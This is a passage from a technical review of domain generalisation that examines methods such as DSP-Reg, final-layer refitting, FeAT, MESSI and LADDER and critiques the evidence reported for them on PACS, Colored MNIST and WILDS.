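
DSP-Reg updates the coefficients $c_k$ every two passes through the data. Fishr compares similar gradient statistics but penalises their differences between domains directly, whereas DSP-Reg uses the differences to decide which weights' gradients to penalise most.

On PACS, DSP-Reg scored 87.5%, compared with 85.5% without the penalty. Setting every $c_k$ to 1 gave 85.8%, and never updating the coefficients gave 85.7%, so the gain seems to depend on tracking the uneven weights as they change during training.

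Han and colleagues argue that a weight with a large $c_k$ encodes something specific to a domain, but this interpretation is less secure than these results. If one hospital treats more advanced cancers, for example, the weights that detect irregular cells can have different sensitivities there even though irregular cells mean the same thing in every hospital. The penalty is also zero wherever the gradient of the pooled loss is zero, however large the coefficients are, so it doesn't rule out a solution that relies on a spurious feature. In practice, gradients from small batches are rarely zero, and the penalty may work partly by favouring flat regions, where those gradients are small.

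DSP-Reg averaged 66.7% over the five datasets, and Han and colleagues describe it as better than the state of the art. Their main comparison leaves out SWAD, DiWA and ERM++, which all have higher reported averages. It also uses DomainBed's original score of 63.3% for ERM, although Cha and colleagues had already raised this to 64.2% by training for longer.

### What general-purpose methods cannot fix

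The sceptics' evidence comes mostly from averages over datasets where the images change but the correct labels probably don't. Ramé and colleagues' theory explains why such datasets favour their method. If the networks fit the training domains almost perfectly and the labels contain no noise, the average squared bias in the new domain is approximately

$$\int_{\text{seen}}\big(f_T(x)-f_S(x)\big)^2p_T(x)\,dx+\int_{\text{unseen}}\big(f_T(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2p_T(x)\,dx .$$

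Here $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the correct labelling rules in the training and test domains, and $\bar f$ is the average prediction over training runs. The first integral covers inputs that can occur in training and measures how much the rule has changed. The second covers inputs that can't occur there, for which the training data don't determine the right prediction. Ramé and colleagues cite an earlier "no free lunch" theorem, under which the second integral is irreducible when one compares raw inputs. A good pretrained extractor can help by giving a sketch and a photograph similar features, which supports the sceptics' emphasis on pretraining, but it can't help if the labelling rule itself has changed.

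Colored MNIST illustrates that limit. A classifier that follows colour is 20 points more accurate than one that follows shape if colour agrees with the label in 95% of a new domain's images, but 65 points less accurate if it agrees in 10%. The training domains are the same in both cases, so no method can choose the better classifier in both without further information.

Ramé and colleagues report these accuracies on the domain that reverses colour, taking the scores for ERM, IRM and Fishr from earlier papers:

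| Method | Training-domain validation | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 28.7% |
| IRM | 10.2% | 58.5% |
| Fishr | 10.1% | 58.9% |
| Weights averaged along one run | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| DiWA, 20 runs | 10.6% | 10.6% |

With test-domain validation, IRM beats ERM by about 30 points on one of the three test domains in one of DomainBed's seven datasets, while averaging does worse than ERM there. The gain therefore adds only about 1.4 points to DomainBed's overall average, and it does not appear in the five-dataset averages that later papers report. Methods that target spurious features can also make a large difference on CelebA, where Deep Feature Reweighting nearly doubled worst-group accuracy.

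Sceptics can reply that these gains depend on extra information. Deep Feature Reweighting needs group labels, and IRM and Fishr do no better than ERM on the reversed colours when validation uses only the training domains. A constraint is therefore most likely to be worth adding when a researcher already suspects a particular spurious feature and has some data to check whether the network still relies on it.

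## Which part of the network fails on a new domain

A target-assisted refit helps show which part of a network fails on a new domain. It freezes the features and fits a new final layer to them using labelled data from that domain. If accuracy stays low, the features lack something a linear layer needs. If accuracy rises sharply, the features could support a good final layer, but ordinary training did not find it.

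### Refitting the final layer with test-domain data

Rosenfeld and colleagues ran this refit on DomainBed datasets. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training domains, froze its features, and fitted a logistic regression to images from the training domains and the test domain together. They measured accuracy on other images from the test domain, so the classifier couldn't score well by memorising labels.

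For comparison, they trained a whole network on the same mixture of domains. No domain is new to that network, so its accuracy is a rough ceiling for domain generalisation. The refit scored about 10 to 15 points above the best existing methods. It usually came close to the ceiling and sometimes passed it. On a few domains it fell about 5 points short, and some of that gap seems to come from the features.

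A linear classifier with 2,048 features per image can fit many patterns, so a refit might succeed on the features of almost any large network. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this by refitting on the features of the pretrained network, before any training on the DomainBed images, and found that accuracy was not reliably good. ERM on photographs, paintings and cartoons must therefore improve the features for sketches too. When the researchers reduced the number of features, the overall pattern held, but a large reduction narrowed the refit's lead over ordinary ERM, so part of the refit's success depends on having many features.

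A good final layer therefore exists, but finding it from the training domains alone seems hard. DARE, the same paper's attempt to do so, beat reweighted ERM on frozen features by at most 2.9 points in any domain, much less than the refit gained. Either better methods remain to be found or the training domains don't contain the necessary information, and we can't tell which from the refit.

### Splitting the error into four parts

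Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, divide the test error more finely. Let $\mathrm{err}_e(w)$ be the error rate in domain $e$ when the final layer has weights $w$, with the features frozen, and let $T$ be the test domain. They measure four error rates:

$$E_0=\frac1K\sum_{e=1}^{K}\mathrm{err}_e(w),\qquad E_1=\min_{w'}\mathrm{err}_T(w'),\qquad E_2=\mathrm{err}_T(\tilde w),\qquad E_3=\mathrm{err}_T(w).$$

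Here $w$ is the final layer that the network learned in training, and $\tilde w$ is the one with the lowest average error over the training and test domains together. $E_0$ is thus the training error and $E_3$ the ordinary test error. $E_1$ comes from a refit on the test domain alone, and $E_2$ from a joint refit like that of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The test error is then a sum of differences:

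$$E_3=\underbrace{E_0}_{\text{underfitting}}+\underbrace{(E_1-E_0)}_{\text{inseparability}}+\underbrace{(E_2-E_1)}_{\text{misalignment}}+\underbrace{(E_3-E_2)}_{\text{non-invariance}} .$$

Underfitting means that the network does badly even in the training domains. Inseparability means that no linear layer can separate the classes in the test domain. Misalignment means that a linear layer can separate them there, but no such layer also works in the training domains. Non-invariance means that a single layer would work in all the domains, but training produced a different one.

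Colored MNIST makes a convenient example. Suppose the extractor outputs exactly two features, shape and colour. The best final layer depends on the data used to fit it:

| Data used to fit the final layer | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Error when the colours reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 1.10 | 1.73 | 90% |
| Training and test domains together | 1.10 | 0.41 | 25% |
| Test domain alone | 1.10 | $-2.20$ | 10% |

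The training error is 15%, so the four parts are 15, $-5$, 15 and 65 points, which add up to 90. Non-invariance is by far the largest, so here the final layer is at fault. (The first part is a misnomer in this case, since the training error comes from the deliberately wrong labels. The second is negative because a classifier fitted to the test domain has an easier task than one fitted to the training domains.)

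The same example shows that refitting the final layer can give an overly optimistic estimate of the achievable error. The refitted layer reaches 10% error only by using the reversed colours, while a method that ignores colour has an expected error of at least 25%.

Galstyan and colleagues approximate the best final layers with logistic regression, which doesn't always find them. On their own version of coloured digits, where each domain gives the digits new random colours, the features separated the classes well even in unseen domains, but the error usually still exceeded 80% because of misalignment, non-invariance or both.

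On the tumour patches, by contrast, non-invariance was the largest part of the error at the test hospital during the first few passes through the data. Later, inseparability contributed most in the networks that performed well, and its size varied a lot between random seeds. The part of the network that fails can therefore change during a single training run, so it is risky to blame either part after examining only one finished network.

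### Frozen features on the tumour patches

If ordinary training damages the features for unseen hospitals, freezing good features from the start should help. Galstyan and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with BYOL, which needs no labels. They trained only a final layer on the tumour patches. The table gives error rates at the two hospitals outside the training set.

| Method | Extractor | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
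|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | DenseNet-121, trained from random weights | 0.164 | 0.287 |
| ERM | Frozen BYOL features | 0.138 | 0.077 |
| ERM without weight decay | Frozen BYOL features | 0.097 | 0.070 |
| Spectral decoupling | Frozen BYOL features | 0.111 | 0.070 |
| Group DRO | Frozen BYOL features | 0.140 | 0.078 |
| IRM | Frozen BYOL features | 0.147 | 0.081 |
| Estimated floor | Frozen BYOL features | 0.123 | 0.062 |

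The architecture, the pretraining and whether the extractor's weights are updated all change between the first two rows, so the large fall from 0.287 to 0.077 can't be attributed to freezing alone. A fair test of freezing would compare the frozen ResNet-50 with the same pretrained network after fine-tuning. Koh and colleagues' experiment with one added slide also suggests that a network trained from random weights can learn to classify these patches much better, so the original error isn't a limit of the DenseNet design.

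Galstyan and colleagues take the results as encouragement to work on the final layer, but the comparisons among frozen features support this only weakly at the test hospital. Removing weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, lowered the error there from 0.077 to 0.070, and the estimated floor is 0.062. A perfect final layer could therefore remove about 1.5 points of error, whereas the error fell by 21 points with the change of extractor. The final layer mattered more at the validation hospital, where removing weight decay lowered the error by about four points, to 0.097. This is below the floor of 0.123, which confirms that the floor is only an estimate.

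A different refit suggests that the final layer is at fault. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, report 74.3% accuracy on Camelyon17 for ERM and 95.1% after refitting the final layer on ERM's features. (This group is not the one that developed rationale invariance.) The refit could not have scored so high if those features had failed to separate tumour from healthy tissue. The two refits may disagree simply because their networks differed, given how much inseparability varies with the seed. The 95.1% may also be inflated. Chen and colleagues split the training and test data at random, and if patches from one slide were in both sets, the classifier had an easier task than it would have on new slides from the same hospital.

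### Why ERM uses a spurious feature it does not need

On Colored MNIST, colour helps ERM predict the training labels, since shape alone predicts them only 75% of the time. But networks also rely on the background in photographs where the animal's shape is enough to determine the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, explain how this can happen even in very easy tasks.

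In these tasks, the reliable features determine the label and have the same distribution in every domain. The spurious feature takes two values in training and is independent of the reliable features given the label. The classifier receives the two kinds of feature as separate inputs. The theorems cover linear classifiers, so they describe a final layer that fails despite ideal features.

It isn't obvious that such a classifier should fail. Suppose the reliable feature always equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and the spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. The maximum-margin classifier, which keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, gives the spurious feature zero weight because even a few cows on sand count as much as the many cows on grass.

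Real animals vary more than this, however, and a large group is likely to contain harder examples than a small one. A thousand cows on grass will include a few that barely look like cows, while ten cows on sand may include none. Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew.

To see its effect, let $w$ be the weight on a reliable feature and $w_s$ the weight on a spurious feature with values $\pm1$. Suppose the hardest example with a typical background has a reliable feature of only 0.2 in the direction of its label, while the hardest with an unusual background has 1. The maximum-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights that gives every example a score of at least 1 in the right direction:

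$$0.2\,w+w_s\ge 1,\qquad w-w_s\ge 1 .$$

Without the spurious background feature, $w$ would have to be 5. With it, $w=1.67$ and $w_s=0.67$ are enough, and the length of the weight vector falls from 5 to 1.80. The maximum-margin classifier therefore uses the background, although the reliable feature alone classifies every example correctly. If a new domain reverses the backgrounds, the hardest typical example scores $0.2\times1.67-0.67=-0.33$, and the classifier misclassifies it.

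Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let $\rho$ be the length of the weights needed to classify the minority examples from the reliable features alone, divided by the length needed for all the examples. Then

$$1-2\sqrt{\rho}\;\le\; w_s\;\le\;\frac1\rho-1 .$$

As the spurious correlation gets stronger, the minority shrinks and usually becomes easier to classify, so $\rho$ falls towards 0 and $w_s$ must approach at least 1. When $\rho$ is close to 1, $w_s$ must be small. The theorem assumes that larger groups need larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on handwritten digits and on small photographs from CIFAR-10, but did not prove why it happens.

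The second imbalance, a statistical skew, arises from gradient descent and doesn't require hard examples. Early in training, every example has about the same loss, so the first steps follow the average example. If the spurious feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, these steps move its weight in proportion to $2p-1$, which is 0.9 when $p$ is 0.95. The gradients shrink as the classifier improves, so later steps take a very long time to undo the early ones. After training for time $t$, the spurious feature's contribution to the score, relative to that of the reliable features, is at most of order

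$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}.$$

Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves this bound.

To isolate the statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a spurious feature that disagreed. They built a second dataset by duplicating the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no harder examples, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on the second dataset still relied more on the spurious feature than those trained on the first, for both digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

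Both skews help explain why Deep Feature Reweighting works. Groups of equal size remove the statistical skew, and they should also reduce the geometric one, since no group has many more chances to contain a hard example. But the neural network experiments trained every layer, so they don't show how much of the reliance on spurious features arose in the final layer and how much in the extractor.

### Reliable features that ERM learns too weakly

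Chen and colleagues study how the extractor acquires its features. They train a small two-layer network on inputs with a reliable and a spurious feature. The reliable feature disagrees with the label at the same rate $\alpha$ in every domain, while the spurious feature's rate $\beta_e$ varies between domains. They prove that ERM strengthens both features throughout training, but strengthens the spurious one faster if it disagrees with the label less often on average than the reliable one does.

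On Colored MNIST, $\alpha$ is 0.25 and the average $\beta_e$ is 0.15. At the start of training, the pull towards each feature is proportional to the average product of feature and label, which is $1-2\times0.25=0.5$ for shape and $1-2\times0.15=0.7$ for colour. ERM therefore learns shape as well as colour, which is why a refit can succeed. If shape were much more weakly linked to the label, or training stopped early, the features might contain very little information about shape.

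An invariance penalty may not fix this. Chen and colleagues prove that a network trained from random weights with a heavy IRMv1 penalty learns neither the reliable feature nor the spurious one. If ERM has first learned both features well, the next step with IRMv1 strengthens the reliable one and weakens the spurious one. But if ERM has barely learned the reliable feature, IRMv1 weakens it further. Whether the penalty works can therefore depend on how much ERM training comes before it.

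Their remedy, feature augmented training (FeAT), looks for new features in the images that the network gets wrong. After each round, it divides the training images into a set $D^r$ that the network classified correctly and a set $D^a$ that it misclassified. On Colored MNIST, a network that follows colour misclassifies the images whose colour disagrees with their label, and within that set shape becomes the more useful feature. The next round starts with a new final layer $w_k$ and trains it together with the extractor $h_\theta$ on the loss

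$$\max_{i}\; R_{D^a_i}(\theta,w_k)+\lambda\sum_i R_{D^r_i}(\theta,w_i).$$

The first term is the highest loss on any of the misclassified sets, so the extractor has to learn features that help there. The second applies the earlier final layers to the images they classified correctly, which helps the extractor keep old features. At the end, FeAT averages the final layers from all the rounds. The experiments used a lighter version that keeps only the most recent sets and final layer.

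When Chen and colleagues froze the features and applied IRMv1 to Colored MNIST, accuracy in the test domain, where the colours are reversed, was 59.8% with ERM's features and 70.6% with FeAT's. FeAT's result depended heavily on the number of rounds, with accuracy at 11.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 10.1% after three. The third round also cut accuracy on images previously classified correctly from 88.1% to 43.8%, and a researcher could use that drop to decide when to stop without looking at the test domain.

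The evidence from WILDS is less clear. Chen and colleagues refitted the final layer on features from ERM and from FeAT, with these results:

| Dataset and score | ERM, original final layer | Refit on ERM features | Refit on FeAT features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 74.3 | 95.1 | 95.3 |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments), worst-group accuracy | 55.5 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| FMoW, worst-case accuracy | 33.6 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
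| iWildCam, macro F1 (a score that weights all species equally) | 28.2 | 23.2 | 23.5 |
| Amazon (product reviews), accuracy at the 10th percentile | 51.1 | 48.0 | 49.3 |

FeAT's features improved the refit by at most 1.6 points. The evidence that ERM misses useful features is therefore much stronger on coloured digits than on these datasets, where the final layer seems to matter more. On iWildCam and Amazon, however, refitting made the results worse. When a dataset had suitable validation data from shifted domains, Chen and colleagues refitted the layer on that instead of on test-domain data. A final layer fitted to one set of new cameras or reviewers evidently may not suit another.

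### Classifiers on earlier layers

Refitting the final layer uses only the features that reach it, so the result can't show whether earlier layers computed useful information that later layers discarded. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, look for such information by freezing a trained network and fitting a separate linear classifier to each layer's output.

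In one set of experiments, the classifiers were fitted with plenty of labelled data from the shifted distribution. For ResNets, the best earlier layer beat the last features by 16.8 points on Colored MNIST, 6.3 points on CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise and other corruptions, and 1.6 points on the similar CIFAR-100. For vision transformers, the corresponding differences were 1.1, 1.3 and $-0.2$ points. The last features of a ResNet can lack much useful information, but the large gain on Colored MNIST doesn't carry over to transformers.

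In other experiments, they fitted the classifiers with the original training data only. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 79.4% with the last features and 87.1% with the best earlier layer. On CelebA, it rose from 56.0% to 82.0%. A comparison of two neighbouring layers on Waterbirds helps explain these gains:

| Data used to fit the classifier | Last features | Features one layer earlier |
|---|---|---|
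| Shifted validation data | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| Original training data | 79.4% | 86.7% |

A classifier refit on shifted data did equally well with features from either layer, so the last layer's features still contain what it needs to recognise the birds. When the classifier was fit on the original training data, the earlier layer's features did much better, which makes them more useful for a method that has no data from new domains.

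Uselis and Oh suspect that the last features fit the training images too closely, perhaps because the network memorises examples from rare groups. They test this by measuring how far a layer moves new images of a group away from the group's training images. If $d_{\text{new}}$ is the average squared distance between new and training images, and $d_{\text{train}}$ the average among the training images themselves, the sensitivity of the layer is

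$$\Big|1-\frac{d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{train}}}\Big| .$$

The score is 0 if the average squared distance between new images and training images is the same as that among the training images, and 0.5 if it is 50% larger. For rare groups in CelebA, the score was clearly higher at the last features than at earlier layers, which fits the explanation but doesn't establish memorisation as the cause.

These experiments are not pure domain generalisation, even when the classifiers saw only the original training data, because Uselis and Oh chose the layer by its accuracy on labelled validation data that already contained the shift. For Colored MNIST, that data was half of the test set. The best layer differed between datasets, so a researcher without shifted data would have to guess. The layer just before the last features is a reasonable guess, since it did better than the last features on all three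 group-based datasets for which they compared every layer.

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, combine features from every layer. They fit a linear classifier to every layer's output on group-balanced data, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. They then keep the features with the largest weights and fit a new final layer to them. Worst-group accuracy was higher than with ordinary Deep Feature Reweighting on CelebA (88.6% against 86.0%) but lower on Waterbirds (90.9% against 92.8%). On HAM10000, a set of skin images, it was higher (69.7% against 67.3%), but the difference was about as large as the spread between runs.

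Most of the features this method selected on the skin images came from late layers, and Hameed and colleagues saw similar trends on the other datasets. Early layers therefore seem to add a little to the last layer's features when balanced data are available, but they don't replace them. The Waterbirds result agrees with that of Uselis and Oh, who found almost nothing to gain from an earlier layer once they could use shifted data for fitting.

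### Features that mix reliable and spurious information

A refit can also raise accuracy without removing the network's dependence on a spurious feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied Deep Feature Reweighting to photographs of skin lesions. Almost half of the benign lesions in the training data had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches into some malignant validation and test images to create the missing group of malignant lesions with patches.

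| Group | ERM | Deep Feature Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report a rise in worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that did worst under ERM. After the refit, benign lesions without a patch do worst, at 77.7%, so worst-group accuracy as usually defined rises by 13 points instead of 21. The refitted classifier also does better on both classes when a patch is present, which is odd. The pasted patches may look different from the real ones, in which case the classifier could use the type of patch to tell the classes apart.

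They then used activation maps to see which parts of an image each feature responds to. Some features responded to the lesion alone and others mainly to the patch or the image's edges. A third group, the mixed features, responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Refitting gave many of the patch features a weight of zero but kept some of the mixed ones. A final layer can change how much a mixed feature counts, but it can't separate the two things the feature responds to. Separating them would require changing the extractor or using an earlier layer where they are still separate.

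Le and colleagues warn against generalising from this one dataset and question the accuracy of activation maps. Still, mixed features could plausibly explain why a refit sometimes performs worse than training the whole network.

Researchers who have labelled data from the new domain can retrain selected layers instead of only the final layer or the whole network. In this method, which Lee and colleagues call surgical fine-tuning, the best choice of layers depends on the kind of shift. This makes sense because a new camera that blurs its pictures changes the input to the first layers, whereas a reversed colour leaves the features readable and mainly requires different weights on them.

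## Whether removing differences between domains helps or harms

Making features match across domains can force a classifier to make mistakes. Suppose 50% of the patches from one hospital contain tumour, and 90% of those from another. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both hospitals, any final layer predicts tumour equally often in both. If it predicts tumour for 50% of patches, it misses at least 40 tumours in every 100 patches at the second hospital. If it predicts tumour for 70%, it misclassifies at least 20 in every 100 patches at each hospital.

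In general, a classifier that labels a share $q$ of images positive, when the true share is $p$, is wrong on at least $|p-q|$ of them. The error rates at hospitals $A$ and $B$ therefore satisfy

$$\epsilon_A+\epsilon_B\;\ge\;|p_A-q|+|p_B-q|\;\ge\;|p_A-p_B|=0.4 .$$

Han Zhao, Remi Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, prove a version that also covers features that match only approximately:

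$$\epsilon_A+\epsilon_B\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_A,Y_B)-d_{JS}(Z_A,Z_B)\Big)^2 .$$

Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The first distance compares the two domains' labels $Y$, and the second compares their features $Z$. The inequality holds whenever the labels differ at least as much as the features do. If 50% of the examples in one domain are positive and 90% in the other, the distance between the labels is 0.38, so with identical features the two error rates add up to at least 7.3 points. This bound is much weaker than the 40 points above, but it shows how the conflict eases as the features are allowed to differ.

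Zhao and colleagues studied domain adaptation, where the second hospital has no labels and nothing in training would reveal the mistake. In domain generalisation, every training hospital has labels, so the classification loss counteracts the alignment penalty. Resampling the patches so that each hospital has the same share of tumours removes the conflict during training.

### Matching within classes

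Class-conditional alignment, as in CDANN, avoids the forced error differently, by comparing features only within each class. The second hospital can therefore keep its larger share of tumour-like features. If the match is perfect, the final layer has the same error rate on tumour patches in both hospitals, and likewise on healthy patches. A layer that correctly classifies 95% of tumour patches and 85% of healthy ones is 90% accurate at the first hospital and 94% at the second.

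The probabilities can still be wrong, because a single final layer gives an ambiguous patch the same probability of tumour at both hospitals, even though tumours are more common at the second. Class-conditional alignment also assumes that each class will produce the same features in the new domain, which nobody can check in advance.

This assumption is most natural when the label causes the input, as when a tumour changes how cells look. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* makes this connection, and points out that existing methods mostly assume suitable invariant features exist and do not specify how to construct them. The assumption is less natural when the input causes the label. If people rate the same sentences differently, the sentences one person calls offensive need not resemble those another person calls offensive.

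### How each added domain narrows the choice of features

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* argues that even class-conditional alignment becomes too restrictive as the number of domains grows. It analyses an objective that rewards information about the label and penalises information about the domain $D$:

$$I(Z;Y)-\lambda\sum_{i<j} I\big(Z;D\mid Y,\,D\in\{i,j\}\big).$$

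Each term in the sum measures how well the features distinguish two domains once the label is known. There is one term for each pair of domains, so three domains give three terms and six give fifteen. The terms can't be negative, so adding a domain can't raise the best achievable value. The paper also proves that if the features satisfy every constraint exactly, the information they carry about the label can't increase.

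The proof treats $I(Z;Y)$ as the same quantity before and after a domain is added, although the new images would normally change it. A bigger problem is that losing information about the label isn't always harmful. With only the first training domain of Colored MNIST, there is no other domain to compare it with, so the features can include colour. Adding the second domain excludes colour, because its relation to the label differs there. Colour carries about 0.53 bits about the label in the first domain and shape only 0.19, so the features lose most of their information about the label, which is what an invariance method is meant to do. The loss is harmful only if the excluded feature would have helped in the new domain.

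The paper's own method, MESSI, lets different groups of domains share different features. It adds six small networks, called experts, after a shared extractor. A router weights the experts for each image, and the final layer receives the weighted average of their outputs. Each expert's alignment penalty counts most for the classes and domains that the router sends to it. For example, photographs and paintings of dogs could share one expert, while sketches of dogs use another.

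To see how much alignment is useful, the paper varied the weight of the penalty on one split of PACS:

| Penalty weight | Difference between domains within each class | Accuracy of a classifier that identifies the domain | Accuracy in the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0548 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.0262 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0251 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0219 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
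| 1 | 0.0211 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

Accuracy peaks at a weight of 0.01, when a classifier can still identify the domain of nine images in ten. A weight of 0.1 hides the domain better, but the gain disappears. At a weight of 10, both accuracies are close to chance, which is 33% for three training domains and about 14% for seven classes. An extractor that maps every image to nearly the same point would give the same result, so the last row probably reflects a collapse of the features as a whole. The rows for 0.1 and 1 are better evidence that removing domain information has a cost. (The scores for 0, 0.001 and 0.1 agree to two decimal places, a surprising coincidence given spreads of about one point.)

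The sweep appears to use MESSI's selective penalty, so choosing which domains to align doesn't remove the need to keep the penalty moderate.

A separate comparison on all of PACS used the same architecture throughout to test which domains to align. Aligning every pair of domains lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 87.1%. Aligning mainly the pairs that the router selected gave 89.0%, no better than no alignment. Accuracy reached 90.9% only with two further terms, one that makes the router's choices more confident and one that spreads the images across the experts. MESSI without its alignment penalty scored 86.9%. In this comparison, selective alignment therefore helped only when combined with the routing terms.

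The paper also tested the claim about the number of domains, using rotated, coloured digits. It increased the number of domains from 3 to 17 while keeping the number of training images fixed. In the test domain, colour had no link to the label. With a light penalty, CORAL's accuracy rose from 50.8% with three domains to 72.0% with nine, then fell to 69.4% with 17. With a penalty 500 times heavier, its accuracy peaked at 67.7% and fell to 59.8%. MESSI's accuracy peaked at 75.3%, about the most that could be expected with a quarter of the labels flipped, and ended at 73.5%.

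The steeper fall under a heavier penalty fits the argument. But the comparison includes no network without alignment, and each domain has fewer images as the number of domains grows, so we can't tell how much of the fall comes from alignment. The first few extra domains also helped far more than the later ones hurt.

### Letting the prediction depend on the domain

All these methods are meant to find one rule that works in every domain. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, study the case where no such rule exists because the best label for the same input differs between domains. They call this form of concept shift posterior drift.

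Their remedy, domain-informed ERM, gives the classifier a description $m$ of the domain along with the input $x$, and otherwise trains as usual:

$$\min_f\;\frac1K\sum_{e=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\ell\big(f(x_{ei},m_e),\,y_{ei}\big).$$

The description might be an annotator's age and home region, or other reviews by the same customer.

Suppose two equally large groups of annotators read the same sentence, and 90% of the first group call it offensive but only 20% of the second do. A classifier that doesn't know which group an annotator belongs to does best by predicting "offensive", which is wrong 45% of the time. A classifier that knows the group predicts "offensive" for the first and "not offensive" for the second, and is wrong 15% of the time.

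Zhu and colleagues bound this gain in general. Let $R_{\text{pool}}$ and $R_{\text{DI}}$ be the lowest possible error rates without and with the description, and let $\gamma$ be the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest labels once the description is known. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{disagree}}\big]\;\le\;R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{DI}}\;\le\;\Pr(\text{disagree}),$$

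where "disagree" means that the two best classifiers give different labels. In the example they disagree about the second group, which is half the cases, and the gap there is $0.8-0.2=0.6$. The lower bound is therefore 30 points, which is also the actual gain, and the upper bound is 50.

Giving a classifier information about the domain doesn't help if the same classifier is best in every domain. Zhu and colleagues think this holds for PACS, since a picture of a dog shows a dog in any style. They froze several pretrained encoders and trained a linear classifier on the image features together with an encoded phrase such as "a pencil sketch". Adding the phrase raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.6 points with small encoders and by at most 0.8 with large ones. For Amazon reviews, the classifier had to predict a customer's star rating and also received 20 other reviews by that customer. Average accuracy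 rose from 72.2% to 73.4%.

On a dataset of sentiment ratings, adding the annotators' demographic profiles raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. This gain is hard to believe without replication, because the profiles would have to explain nearly all the disagreement between annotators, and an earlier method that used the same profiles reached only 54.2%.

Domain-informed ERM assumes that the new domain comes from the same population as the training domains, and that its description is informative about its labelling rule. When the description consists of unlabelled inputs from the new domain, the method falls outside domain generalisation as most researchers now define it. However, Zhu and colleagues point out that the original 2011 formulation let the classifier use the distribution of test inputs.

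### Weighting the training domains by similarity

*Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps information about the domain, but uses it only to decide which training domains to trust. Its method, LADDER, trains one encoder for content and another for style. It uses gradient reversal to remove domain information from the content features, as in DANN, and trains the style encoder to preserve that information. It then freezes both encoders and fits a separate classifier to each training domain's content features.

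At test time, LADDER computes style features for a set of unlabelled images from the new domain and measures the distance $d_e$ between their distribution and that of each training domain. Among the nearest training domains, classifier $e$ gets the weight

$$w_e=\frac{\exp(-d_e/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(-d_j/\tau)},$$

and the final logits are the weighted average of the classifiers' logits. With two domains at distances 0.2 and 0.6 and $\tau=0.2$, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the classifiers give a class logits of 2 and $-1$, the result is 1.64.

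Adding style features to a linear classifier wouldn't have the same effect. Jiang and colleagues prove that such a classifier can't capture a rule in which style changes the importance of the content features, because the amount style adds to each logit doesn't depend on the content. This limit also applies to the PACS experiment by Zhu and colleagues, where the phrase could only shift each class's logit by a constant.

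LADDER assumes that domains with similar styles have similar labelling rules, and it needs a training domain near the new one in style. One term in the error bound of Jiang and colleagues scales as $(k/K)^{1/d}$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours used, $K$ the number of training domains and $d$ the dimension of the space of styles. With five dimensions, multiplying $K$ by ten reduces this term by only 37%.

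Their results on two WILDS datasets show that the weights can matter a little or a lot:

| Method | FMoW, accuracy | iWildCam, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7% | 42.3% | 11.2% |
| ARM-CML, an earlier method that also uses unlabelled test images | 47.9% | 54.1% | 14.7% |
| LADDER with equal weights | 49.7% | 44.4% | 4.5% |
| LADDER | 50.2% | 61.7% | 11.6% |

On the satellite images of FMoW, equal weights give 3.0 of the 3.5 points that LADDER gains over ERM, and they require no images from the new domain. On iWildCam, the weights raise accuracy by 17 points, but macro F1, which counts every species equally, is hardly better than with ERM. The weights may favour cameras with a similar mix of animals, which would help with common species and do little for rare ones. Most of the gain would then come from label frequencies.

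### Working out the new rule from unlabelled data

Partial invariance is meant to calculate how the labelling rule has changed. It requires a measured variable that the label affects in the same way in every domain.

Suppose a disease raises a blood marker. Among 60-year-olds, the marker averages 10 in patients with the disease and 2 in those without it, in every hospital. How common the disease is at that age differs between hospitals. If 60-year-olds at a new hospital have an average marker of 6, the share $p$ with the disease satisfies

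$$10p+2(1-p)=6,\qquad p=0.5 .$$

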